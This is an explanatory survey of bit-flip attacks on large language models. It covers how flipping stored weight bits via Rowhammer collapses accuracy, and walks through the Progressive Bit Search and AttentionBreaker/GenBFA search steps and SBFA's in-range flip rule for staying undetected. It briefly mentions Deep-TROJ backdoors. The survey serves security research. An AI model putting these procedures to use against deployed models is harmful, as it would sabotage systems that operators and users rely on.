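# Bit-Flip Attacks That Collapse the Performance of Large Language Models

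## Bit flips in stored weights, and what was believed before 2024

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes a few of the bits (binary digits) stored for a trained neural network, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, to make the network misbehave. These bits encode the network's weights (also called parameters), the learned numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights, which sit in the memory of a server or a graphics card while the model runs. The attacker alters only these weights, not the model's inputs or program code.

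Researchers studied bit-flip attacks on image classifiers for several years before looking closely at large language models, partly because a few wrong weights seemed unlikely to do much harm to such a large network. Then *GenBFA* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) reported that three flips could ruin a model with eight billion parameters, and *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reduced the number to one. A bigger model has more spare capacity to absorb damage but also gives an attacker more bits to choose from, so it isn't obvious whether size makes a model more or less vulnerable.

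### How a weight is stored, and what one flip does to it

Most of the work on bit flips in language models concerns two number formats. The first, INT8, stores each weight as an 8-bit integer. The weight's actual value is that integer times a separate scale that many weights share. The integers use two's complement encoding, in which the first bit (the sign bit) counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

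With a scale of 0.01, the integer 5 (bits 00000101) stands for a weight of 0.05. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, which is 4, or 0.04, and a change that small will rarely matter. Flipping the sign bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, or −1.23. The weight has changed sign, and its magnitude is almost 25 times as large.

INT8 does limit the damage, since no single flip can change the integer by more than 128. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) scaled each layer so that its largest weight became 127. The worst flip therefore moves a weight by only slightly more than the size of the layer's largest weight (by 1.28 in the example, where the largest weight is 1.27).

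The second format, BF16, is a 16-bit floating-point number, and it has no comparable ceiling. It consists of one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form an integer *E*, and seven mantissa bits that form an integer *m*. For ordinary values the weight is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *m*/128).

For 0.5, *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and *m* is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit turns *E* into 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Practically every weight in a model is smaller than 2 in magnitude, so its top exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit adds 128 to the exponent.

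| Format | Value before | Bit flipped | Value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | lowest | 0.04 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | sign | −1.23 |
| BF16 | 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.504 |
| BF16 | 0.5 | sign | −0.5 |
| BF16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |

The last row, which Guo and colleagues work out bit by bit, is for FP16, an older 16-bit format with five exponent bits instead of eight. FP32, the 32-bit format common in the earlier studies, has a longer mantissa than BF16 but the same eight exponent bits, so flipping an exponent bit changes a weight by just as large a factor.

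Weights between 1 and 2 are a complication because their exponent field is 01111111. Flipping the first bit fills the field with ones, a pattern that the floating-point standard reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), which marks an invalid result. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives about 3.1 × 10^38 as the result of this flip on an FP32 weight of 1.5, but under the standard the result is NaN. The difference matters to an attacker because a program can easily check for NaN.

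### Transformers, and how to measure the damage

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum, the main stream, connects the first layer to the last.

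A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, compares one token's query with the keys of the others, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a matrix called the down-projection, which returns the vector to its original length. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors to a standard size along the way, and a last matrix converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

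Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse. For a text of *N* tokens the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually stood at position *t*. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, e^*L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a model that guessed evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000. A damaged model can do worse than even guessing, if it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens.

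The gradient is, for each weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. It gives a cheap estimate of the harm from a change Δ*w*:

Δ*L* ≈ (∂*L*/∂*w*) × Δ*w*.

One backward pass through the network computes this for all the weights at once, so the gradient is the natural starting point for a bit selector, a method that ranks a model's bits by how much damage flipping them is expected to do. But the gradient's estimate holds only for small changes, and a jump from 0.05 to −1.23 isn't small. A good selector therefore uses the gradient to shortlist bits and then tests them.

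Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in general. To measure performance on tasks, most of these studies use MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, where random guessing scores 25%. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful once accuracy falls below 25%, and a critical bit is one that causes this when flipped alone.

### What the attacker has

The usual threat model assumes that the attacker has a full copy of the victim's weights, which the developers of many language models publish. The attacker uses this copy to compute gradients on a small set of example inputs and searches offline, for as long as necessary, for a short list of bits to flip. The attacker then flips those bits in the memory of the machine that serves the model. Lin and colleagues describe a typical setting in which the attacker is a cloud customer without special privileges whose program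 shares hardware with somebody else's model. Since a running model only reads its weights, a flipped bit stays flipped and affects every later query.

The best-known way to cause the flips is Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The attacker's program does not need to write to the victim's data.

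Memory cells differ in whether they can flip and in which direction. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) therefore ranked a network's bits offline, then went down the ranking and skipped each bit for which the memory had no suitable cell. Many later studies assume the attacker can flip whichever bits the search selects, so their flip counts measure how fragile the model is more than how difficult the whole attack is.

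### Image classifiers: one flip, or thirteen

Until about 2019, the standard view was that damage to a neural network's weights reduces its performance only gradually. Engineers routinely delete a large part of a network's weights, or add noise to them, and lose little accuracy. Random memory errors looked similarly harmless. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which errors in 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

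Hong and colleagues objected that such results describe the average case, while an attacker looks for the worst one. They measured the effect of single bit flips in 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights. In eight small networks that recognise handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight in turn and re-tested the network each time. This would have taken too long for the larger networks (942 days for one with 138 million weights), so for those trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping just one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth.

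By that measure, between 40% and 50% of the weights were vulnerable in nearly every network. The worst single flips removed over 90% of the accuracy. The cause was the exponent arithmetic described above. In the networks where the team counted flips by direction, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1, because only a 0-to-1 flip in the exponent can make a typical weight enormous. The oversized weight then produces an oversized internal value, which far outweighs the other values in the layer.

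All of the weights can explode, but only about half were vulnerable. This is because most of these networks used an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and a negative weight that explodes mostly produces negative values. When the team swapped ReLU for a variant that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in one small network rose from 50% to 99%.

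Doubling the width of the layers in that network raised the number of vulnerable weights from 10,972 to 42,812, but the vulnerable share stayed at about 50%. An attacker who flips the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen weight is therefore about as likely to succeed against either version, while an attacker who can choose the weight has about four times as many targets in the wider one.

An attack is still much more likely to succeed if the attacker can choose which bit of a weight to flip. For VGG16, an ImageNet network, Hong and colleagues reported a 42% success rate for an attacker who can flip the top exponent bit of an unknown weight, and roughly 1.3% for one whose flip lands on any of the 32 bits at random. The vulnerability also depends on the number format. Storing the weights of a digit classifier at low precision reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to between 1% and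 2%.

Rakin and colleagues started here. They thought floating-point networks were too easy a target because they had seen ResNet-18, a common image classifier, fail after one random flip in the top exponent position. The INT8 version was much more robust, and 100 random flips lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. Breaking an INT8 network requires searching for which bits to flip, and their method, Progressive Bit Search, became the template for most later work. It repeats the following steps.

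1. Run a small sample of images through the network (256 for ImageNet) and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit. The reference answers are the undamaged network's own outputs, so the attacker needs no correct labels.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient in absolute value. Flip it if the sign of the gradient indicates that the flip will raise the loss.
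3. Measure the loss with that one layer altered, then restore the bit. Do this for all layers.
4. Compare the recorded losses, and make the flip permanent in the layer where the loss was highest.
5. Start again on the damaged network, with fresh gradients, until accuracy is low enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

An INT8 weight with scale *c* is *c* × (−128*b*₇ + 64*b*₆ + … + *b*₀), so the gradient for bit *bᵢ* is the weight's own gradient times *c* times 2^*i*, with a minus sign for the sign bit. The ranking therefore favours high-order bits of weights to which the loss is sensitive. The trial flips in step 3 correct for errors in this rough estimate, but only among one candidate per layer. The search is greedy, since each choice depends on the flips already made, and it does not guarantee the smallest set of flips.

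It still found small sets of bits. On ImageNet, flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Each count below is the median number of flips, over five trials, that brought accuracy under 0.2%.

| Network | Stored bits (INT8) | Accuracy before the attack | Flips needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
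| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

Rakin and colleagues remark that the larger ResNets needed fewer flips. This would be a weak basis for a rule about size, because the difference is two flips and AlexNet, the largest of the four networks, needed the most. In their own results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the larger ResNet needed more flips, with a median of 18 for a 56-layer network and 10 for a 20-layer one.

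They argued that the damage starts in the early layers. In a version of VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 flips confined to the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the chance level, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. They attributed this to early errors growing as each later layer multiplies them, but conceded that this may be too simple for ResNets, where the selected bits were spread more evenly over the layers. They also tried to harden a network by training it with a bit flip in each batch, but this did not help because the search could always find other bits among the 93 million available.

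### Why transformers looked tougher

The belief in graceful degradation returned in a new form when researchers began studying transformers. Das and colleagues, who set out to refute it, state it most clearly. On this view, the redundancy and modularity of transformers let some components compensate for errors in others, so a local fault does less harm than in an older kind of network. Redundancy means that many weights do little or overlapping work, and modularity means that the work is divided among many heads and blocks. Each head or block only adds its contribution to the main stream, so one faulty part should leave the other contributions in place.

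The size of language models made the argument more persuasive. In a model with eight billion weights, a single weight is about a hundred-millionth of one percent of the total. Stored in INT8, such a model has 64 billion bits. If the number of flips needed grew in proportion to the number of bits, the 13 that broke ResNet-18 would become almost 9,000. Nothing in the ImageNet results suggested proportional growth, but nobody had ruled it out for language models.

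Das and colleagues cite two earlier papers as evidence, but neither really tested the claim. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) altered input images, not stored weights. They compared a transformer of about 22 million parameters with ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN, the older standard design for images) of about 25 million. They made this comparison because earlier ones had used large transformers and small CNNs and had trained the two differently.

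In a fair comparison, the transformer lost its advantage on adversarial images, which an attacker has subtly changed to cause errors. When both networks had the same activation function and had trained on such images, the transformer classified 35.50% correctly under a strong combined attack and the ResNet 35.51%. The transformer kept a lead on unusual images that nobody had tailored to fool it, such as photographs of objects in difficult conditions, where it was nine percentage points ahead. Bai and colleagues credited its attention-based architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) cast doubt on that explanation by showing that CNNs without attention could match or exceed transformers after a few design changes. A network that handles difficult images well may still fail completely when one of its weights becomes 10^38.

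The second paper, *Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2024), does concern bit flips. It proposes a defence that finds a transformer's "dead" neurons, whose output stays near zero, and reassigns their connections to the most sensitive weights. If an important weight *W* multiplies an input *X*, the defence sends *X*/2 through *W* and the other *X*/2 through a copy of *W* that replaces a dead connection. The sum is still *WX*, but the gradient for each copy is halved, which misleads a gradient-based search, and damage to one copy affects only half of the signal.

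They measured how many flips it took to lower accuracy by 10% in three small image transformers, of roughly 3 to 19 million parameters. Without the defence, the averages were 13, 15 and 19 flips; with it, they were 46, 51 and 58. Redundancy can therefore protect a transformer whose weights have been rearranged to exploit it. A side experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing whether redundancy also protects an unmodified transformer. When the team removed the least significant 20% of each network, the averages fell from 13, 16 and 20 flips (for versions trained with dropout, a common regularisation method) to 11, 14 and 17. These drops of two or three flips were smaller than the variation between runs.

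Nazari and colleagues also found that some parameters were single points of failure, where one flip could reduce accuracy to zero. This conflicts with the reputation their paper later acquired. In RoBERTa, a transformer that classifies text, they tried single flips on 100 random parameters per layer and found the most vulnerable ones in two of the dense layers, with none in the normalisation steps. They did not pursue this, reasoning that such flips often produce NaN values and so reveal the attack. Their defence addresses an attacker who flips many bits and wants to stay hidden.

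Other work from before November 2024 was similarly mixed. In *What makes vision transformers robust towards bit-flip attack?*, Zhou, Kundu and Beerel sought to explain why image transformers are robust, and found that the bits an attack selects cluster in the classification layer and in the feed-forward parts of the first and last few blocks. But there was a counterexample in language as early as 2021. In *Seeds of SEED*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used simulated memory faults to steer transformer-based translation systems towards sentences of the attacker's choice. According to Nazari and colleagues, that study also found single bit flips that reduced translation quality to nearly zero on the standard BLEU scale.

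The remaining obstacle was the amount of computation the search required. Progressive Bit Search needs a gradient for every bit and a trial run for every layer, and it repeats both for each flip. This is practical on a network with 25 million weights, but with several billion it takes a very large amount of computation. Das and colleagues note that people often cited the size of the search space as itself a reason to think language models safe. That reason holds only as long as nobody finds a more efficient way to search.

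## November 2024: three flips break a model with eight billion parameters

*AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that works at this scale. The paper was first posted on 21 November 2024 and later retitled *GenBFA*. AttentionBreaker is the whole search procedure, and GenBFA is its last stage, an evolutionary algorithm. The main target was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model with 8.03 billion weights. In its INT8 version, Das and colleagues found three bits whose flips reduced accuracy on MMLU from 67.3% to zero.

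### Why the older search cost too much

The journal version of the paper, *AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), reports that the older methods require a lot of computation because they must recompute gradients after every flip, and that they also run out of memory.

Storing a 16-bit gradient for each of the model's 64 billion bits would take about 128 gigabytes, while the weights themselves take about 8. Storing only one gradient per weight would reduce this to about 16 gigabytes, but the backward pass also needs memory for many of the values computed during the forward pass.

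The older search's running time depends on how many flips the attack needs. LLaMA3-8B has 224 weight matrices in its attention and feed-forward blocks, so each round would take one backward pass and 224 trial runs. Three rounds would be practical, but nobody knew in advance that three flips would be enough. If the model had needed the 9,000 or so that proportional growth would imply, the search would have taken 9,000 backward passes and two million trial runs. Das and colleagues did not measure this, and the baseline in their first version is random flipping, so the argument against the older search is based on its expected running time, not on a failed run.

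AttentionBreaker computes the gradient once, on the undamaged model. After that, it only flips some bits, runs the model forward to measure the loss, and restores the bits.

### From eight billion weights to 5,872

The procedure starts by giving every weight a score:

*S* = *α* × |gradient| + (1 − *α*) × |weight|.

Both quantities are first normalised within their matrix, so that the smallest absolute value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The constant *α* sets the balance between them and is 0.5 in most experiments. At that setting, a weight with a normalised magnitude of 0.9 and a normalised gradient of 0.1 scores 0.5, while one with a magnitude of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.7 scores 0.45.

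The first stage ranks the layers. Das and colleagues use "layer" to mean a single weight matrix, rather than one of the model's 32 transformer layers. In each matrix, they flip the top bit of a fixed percentage of the weights, choosing those with the highest scores. They measure the loss on MMLU's astronomy questions, then undo the flips before moving to the next matrix. The flips raised the loss sharply for some matrices and hardly affected it for many others. In the INT8 version of LLaMA3-8B, the sensitive matrices were near the start of the model. Keeping the five most sensitive matrices reduced the search from about 8 billion weights to about 210 million.

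In the second stage, they look for the smallest group of weights that does enough damage. For each of the five matrices, they raise the percentage of flipped weights in steps, from 0.0001% up to 10% if necessary, until the loss passes a threshold. For most models the threshold is 7, a perplexity of about 1,100. They then keep the matrix that reached the threshold with the fewest flips. For LLaMA3-8B, this left 5,872 weights in one matrix.

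| Stage | Weights still in the search |
| --- | --- |
| Whole model | about 8 billion |
| Five most sensitive matrices | about 210 million |
| Smallest subset that passes the loss threshold | 5,872 |
| After the evolutionary search | 3 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many matrices the attack searches. Das and colleagues describe searching five in the main experiment, but in a later test, searching only the most sensitive one worked better than searching three or five, and they write that they used one from then on. With one matrix, the figures in the second row of the table would be smaller, but the outcome would be the same if that matrix was also the one chosen in the second stage.

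### The evolutionary search

An attacker would struggle to flip 5,872 chosen bits in a real memory chip, so the last stage searches for a small subset that does the same damage. Testing every combination is infeasible, since 5,872 weights contain 34 billion groups of three. GenBFA instead uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate subsets, favours the better ones and recombines them over many generations.

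Each candidate is a set of weights whose top bits the attacker would flip. If flipping *n* weights gives a loss of *L*, the fitness of the set is

*f* = *L*/*n* if *L* reaches the threshold, and *f* = −*L*/*n* if it does not.

Suppose that all 5,872 flips together produce a loss of 9 and some set of three flips produces the same loss. The large set has a fitness of 9/5,872, or about 0.0015, and the small one has a fitness of 9/3 = 3, almost 2,000 times as high. A set that fails to reach the threshold, however small, has a negative fitness and so ranks below every set that reaches it.

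The search then goes as follows. In the paper's comparison of algorithms, the population had 100 candidates.

1. Start with the full set of 5,872 weights, and make the other candidates by mutating it. Mutation here only removes weights. Each copy gets a random removal rate, up to 10% in that comparison, and loses each of its weights with that probability.
2. Flip the bits of each candidate in turn, measure the loss, restore the bits and compute the fitness.
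3. Carry the best candidate over to the next generation unchanged, so that the search never loses its best result, and add a mutated copy of it.
4. Choose parents for the remaining places by tournament: draw two candidates at random and keep the fitter one.
5. Cross each parent with the best candidate, usually with a probability of 90%. The offspring takes each of its elements at random from one or the other. Then mutate the offspring.
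6. Repeat from step 2 until the best candidate has stopped improving or the generations run out.

Mutation never adds a weight, so the search can only choose from the 5,872 it started with. It shrinks the set quickly at first and then more slowly. In one test run, the number of flips and the fitness both levelled off after 80 to 90 generations. Das and colleagues also tried four standard methods, including a simple genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, with the same starting population and the same crossover and mutation rules. Their own version converged fastest.

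The printed formulas contain two mistakes that would affect any implementation based on them. The paper defines the best candidate by "arg min", the one with the lowest fitness, although the text describes it as the one with the highest. As printed, the formula would select a single harmless flip with a loss of 2 (fitness −2) over the three flips that break the model (fitness 3). The pseudocode also divides the loss by the number of weights in the entire matrix instead of the number in the candidate set. The matrix size is the same for all candidates, so using fewer flips would no longer raise the fitness. The mistakes are probably only in the write-up, because the plotted runs show fitness rising as the sets shrink, as the text describes.

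### What the flips did

Das and colleagues attacked three language models and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They used INT8 and NF4, a 4-bit format in which each weight is one of 16 fixed values times a scale shared by a small block of weights. BitNet, the smallest model, has ternary weights (−1, 0 or 1). The table shows accuracy on MMLU for the language models and on VQAv2, a test of questions about images, for LLaVA.

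| Model | Weights | Format | Flips | Accuracy before and after | Perplexity before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 8.03 billion | INT8 | 3 | 67.3% → 0% | 12.14 → 4.7 × 10^5 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 8.03 billion | NF4 | 28 | 60.3% → 0% | 12.60 → 3.8 × 10^4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.82 billion | INT8 | 4 | 69.7% → 0% | 11.82 → 3.7 × 10^4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.82 billion | NF4 | 9 | 66.1% → 0% | 11.94 → 3.6 × 10^4 |
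| LLaVA-1.6 | 7.57 billion | INT8 | 15 | 81.4% → 0% | not measured |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7.57 billion | NF4 | 53 | 75.6% → 0% | not measured |
| BitNet-large | 0.73 billion | ternary | 45,811 | 22.1% → 0% | 17.21 → 5.5 × 10^4 |

The first row shows that the number of flips does not grow in proportion to the number of bits. The INT8 rows show no sign of even a slower increase, since a model with 3.8 billion weights took four flips and one with 8 billion took three. But these are only three models from different families, and LLaVA needed five times as many flips as LLaMA3-8B at nearly the same size.

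The number format had a more consistent effect. All three models that the team tested in both formats needed 2 to 9 times as many flips in NF4 as in INT8. The ternary model, BitNet, needed about one flip for every 16,000 weights. A flip can move a ternary weight by at most two steps, so the damage has to come from many weights together. BitNet is a poor test of lost accuracy because it scored 22.1% on MMLU before the attack, which is already below chance. The rise in its perplexity is better evidence that the flips did harm.

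For LLaMA3-8B in INT8, the perplexity after the attack, about 470,000, is higher than even guessing among the model's 128,256 tokens would give. (The abstract of the journal version describes the increase as a factor of 10^5, but the ratio of the two figures is about 39,000.)

The 0% accuracy is lower than random guessing would score on a four-option test. Das and colleagues describe the damaged model's output as mostly arbitrary strings, so it had presumably stopped giving answers that the test could count. *SilentStriker* (2025), a paper about stealthier bit-flip attacks, calls such output the main weakness of GenBFA, because anyone watching the model will see that something is wrong.

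The damage extended beyond the questions used in the search. The team chose bits for their effect on astronomy questions, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to zero, but flipping them also caused large losses in the other MMLU subjects. In a second experiment, they chose bits using AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction word problems, and then ran ten other tests of reasoning, common sense and mathematics. Before the attack, accuracy on the eleven tests was between 64% and 85%. The paper's chart shows values between 0.01 and 0.10 after the attack, on an axis marked in percent.

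Those values cannot all be percentages from a single run. One of the tests, OpenBookQA, has 500 questions, so a single correct answer is worth 0.2%, but its score in the chart is 0.04. If the numbers are fractions, the scores after the attack were between 1% and 10%, which would still be a collapse but would not match the 0% in the main table. In either case, the attacker does not need to know what the victim uses the model for.

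The team made all of these flips in software and did not test whether Rowhammer could produce the three flips on an actual machine. In their threat model, the attacker has elevated privileges and access to the memory that holds the weights.

### Repairing the damaged model

Das and colleagues also tested whether further training could undo the damage. They used LLaMA3-8B in INT8 and the AddSub problems, on which the model scored 85.2% before the attack and 0% after it.

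They first loaded an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they had trained for AddSub on the healthy model, but accuracy stayed at 0%. Then they fine-tuned the attacked model, training it further on AddSub alone for 105 steps. The loss on held-out examples fell from 9.12 to 0.27 and the model now wrote real words instead of random strings, but accuracy was still 0%. In the last test, they set the damaged weights to zero before the same fine-tuning. The loss fell from 9.03 to 0.25, and accuracy reached 79.1%.

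Two models with nearly the same loss differed by 79 percentage points in accuracy. This may be partly because the loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a worked answer to a word problem are easy to predict, and a model can get those right while getting the numbers wrong. The accuracy gap is still surprisingly large for a loss difference of 0.02, and the paper reports only one run of each kind.

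Before fine-tuning, setting the damaged weights to zero lowered the loss only from 9.12 to 9.03, so removing the bad values was not enough to restore the model, perhaps because it relies on these weights so heavily that losing them is about as harmful as corrupting them. If so, fine-tuning could adjust the other weights to make up for a missing value, but not to cancel a large wrong one that keeps entering the calculation.

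This has limited use as a remedy. The repaired model was tested on the task it had just been trained for, so the result is weak evidence about its other abilities. An owner who knows which weights have changed can reload the originals instead.

The paper also proposes, but does not test, a defence that encrypts some of the most critical weights with an XOR cipher, which combines each bit with a bit of a secret key. Without the key, the stored model performs badly and an attacker has nothing useful to analyse. However, anyone can download LLaMA3-8B unencrypted and analyse that copy. The cipher also does not repair flips, because if a bit of an encrypted weight flips in memory, the same bit is flipped in the decrypted weight.

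### Is it an attack on attention?

Despite its name, AttentionBreaker searches the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices, and it scores each weight using only the weight's magnitude and gradient. Nothing in the method is specific to attention, although an illustration in the paper shows a flipped bit in a query matrix spreading errors through the attention scores.

The three bits in the headline result almost certainly lie in a feed-forward matrix. Each feed-forward matrix in LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 × 14,336 = 58,720,256 weights. The second stage flips a round percentage of a matrix, and 0.01% of 58,720,256 is 5,872, the size of the subset that the team found. The attention matrices have either 16.8 million or 4.2 million weights, and no round percentage of those gives 5,872. The count from the first stage also supports this. Five matrices with a total of 210 million weights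 must be three feed-forward matrices and two of the larger attention matrices, because no other combination of five gives that total.

This weakens the illustration's explanation but not the result. It is also relevant to the argument that modularity protects transformers. That argument never fit the feed-forward blocks well, because each block is one large computation that every token passes through.

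### Does the score need gradients?

Das and colleagues repeated the attack with *α* = 0, so that the score depended only on weight magnitude, and found the same three bits. An attacker can therefore skip the backward pass, and the team points out that this also gets around defences that hide or distort gradients. It would help only partly against the defence by Nazari and colleagues, because the reduced gradients would no longer mislead the search, but damage to one copy of a weight would still affect only half of the signal.

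The same result fits poorly with Das and colleagues' argument that gradients matter more in smaller number formats, because flips there change the weights less. In INT8, they could leave the gradients out without weakening the attack. When they compared several values of *α*, 0.5 raised the loss fastest, with 0 and 0.75 close behind.

It isn't obvious why magnitude works so well here. Flipping an exponent bit changes a large floating-point weight more than a small one, but flipping the sign bit of an INT8 weight always changes the integer by 128, so the change is equally large for all weights with the same scale. By the usual estimate, only the gradient should then distinguish these weights.

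There are three possible explanations, which the experiments do not separate. The model may depend most on its large weights, so that turning 127 into −1 does harm by removing something important. If the rows of a matrix have different scales, a large weight is also more likely to be in a row with a large scale, where a flip changes the value more. The normalisation may also contribute. If one gradient in a matrix is far larger than the rest, it becomes 1 and the others end up near 0, so the score mostly ranks weights by magnitude even at *α* = 0.5.

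The score also ignores the sign of the gradient, which Progressive Bit Search checks, so some of AttentionBreaker's 5,872 flips may have slightly improved the model or cancelled each other out. The later stages correct for this by measuring the actual loss, so the score only has to get a few very harmful weights into the shortlist.

### Percentages and comparisons that do not add up

The abstract gives the three flips as 4.129 × 10^−9 percent of the model's "total parameters", but that figure is a share of the bits. Three out of 8.03 billion parameters is about 3.7 × 10^−8 percent, nine times as much. Das and colleagues converted only the attention and feed-forward matrices to INT8. If the other 1.05 billion weights (nearly all of them in the tables that translate between tokens and vectors) stayed at 16 bits, the model has 72.65 billion bits, and three bits are 4.129 × 10^−9 percent of that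 total.

The same count explains another discrepancy. According to the text, flipping 0.8% of the weights in the most sensitive matrix was enough to reach the loss threshold. That would be about 470,000 weights, not 5,872. But the axis of the corresponding plot is in units of 10^−5 percent, and 5,872 is 0.8 × 10^−5 percent of 72.65 billion bits. The percentage for the ternary model, BitNet, is harder to explain. The paper equates 45,811 flips with 5 × 10^−4 percent, but 45,811 is about 0.006% of BitNet's weights, and about 0.003% of its bits if each weight takes two bits.

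These errors do not affect the flip counts. A more serious problem is that the text and the results table disagree about how many random flips cause similar damage. For LLaMA3-8B in INT8, the targeted attack needed three flips. According to the text, random flips would have to change about 0.1% of the bits, or 10^7 times as many. The table lists 9.6 × 10^8 random flips, which is more than 1% of the bits and 320 million times as many. By either figure, the targeted attack needed far fewer flips.

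For BitNet, the disagreement between the table and the text changes the conclusion. The table gives 2 × 10^5 random flips, about four times the 45,811 that the search selected. The text gives a ratio of 10^5, which would mean 4.6 billion flips. That is impossible in a model with 729 million weights, even at two bits per weight. If the table is right, an attacker gains very little by choosing bits carefully in a ternary model, and the model's performance declines almost as gradually as engineers once expected of all neural networks.

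### Three is an upper limit

The search found three flips that break LLaMA3-8B in INT8, but it does not rule out that one or two would be enough. All the candidates come from a single matrix, the method only flips the top bit of a weight, and a genetic algorithm can settle on a good solution when a better one exists. The algorithm runs for 80 generations with 100 candidates each, which amounts to about 8,000 trials. Testing each of the 5,872 shortlisted bits alone would have taken fewer trials and shown directly whether any of them could break the model, but the paper reports no such test. Ten months later, Guo and colleagues reported language models that a single flip could break, with critical bits spread over many layers and several types of weights.

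## 2025: from a finding of tolerance to a single flip

Three months before Guo and colleagues published that result, *How Vulnerable are Large Language Models (LLMs) against Adversarial Bit-Flip Attacks?* (Almalky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested language models against two attacks from research on image classifiers. The first was the gradient-guided search by Rakin, He and Fan (Rakin also co-wrote the later paper), which aims to ruin a model's accuracy. The second, Deep-TROJ, plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a chosen input triggers.

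According to Guo and colleagues, the team restricted the first attack to the sign bits of floating-point weights and saw no obvious loss of performance. Guo and colleagues quote a result for Qwen-1.8B, an Alibaba model with 1.8 billion weights, in FP32. After 500 flips, it still got 94% right on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, so random guessing scores 50%. They don't give the model's accuracy before the attack, but it can't have fallen by more than six percentage points.

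This is less surprising than it sounds, because a sign flip changes a floating-point weight much less than an INT8 one. In the earlier INT8 example, it turned 0.05 into −1.23, but in FP32 the same weight becomes −0.05. The change is always exactly twice the weight's size, so a small weight stays small. The attack made 500 such changes, one for every 3.6 million weights. This is a narrow test of whether language models tolerate bit flips, and it doesn't show that all sign flips are harmless, since a different ranking might have picked worse ones.

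In a paper for another conference that same week, the group did far more damage by replacing whole blocks of weights. The attack in *LLWRA* (Almalky, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) flips a bit in a page frame number rather than in a weight. Page frame numbers are entries in the tables a computer uses to find data in memory, so changing one makes the machine read another block of weights in place of the right one. Random replacements had no serious effect. When the team searched for the most harmful replacements, fewer than five rounds reduced accuracy on classification tasks to the level of guessing, and fewer than nine reduced a text-generating model to random output.

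### Keeping the changed weight in range

Guo and colleagues wanted their attack, SBFA (Sneaky Bit-Flip Attack), to work on both integer and floating-point weights. Floating-point weights pose a problem because flipping a top exponent bit produces a number so large that later calculations can overflow to infinity or NaN. The program may then stop with an error, and anyone who inspects the weights will see an abnormal value.

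Their solution is a rule about which flips the search may consider. If a flip changes a weight *w* by Δ*w*, the result must stay between the smallest and the largest weight in the same layer:

*w*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *w* + Δ*w* ≤ *w*ₘₐₓ.

They illustrate it with an FP16 weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1. The table lists the three flips from their example and two more.

| Bit flipped | New value | Size of the change | Allowed? |
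| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | 32,767.5 | no |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 1 | yes |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.25 | yes |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.5005 | about 0.0005 | yes |

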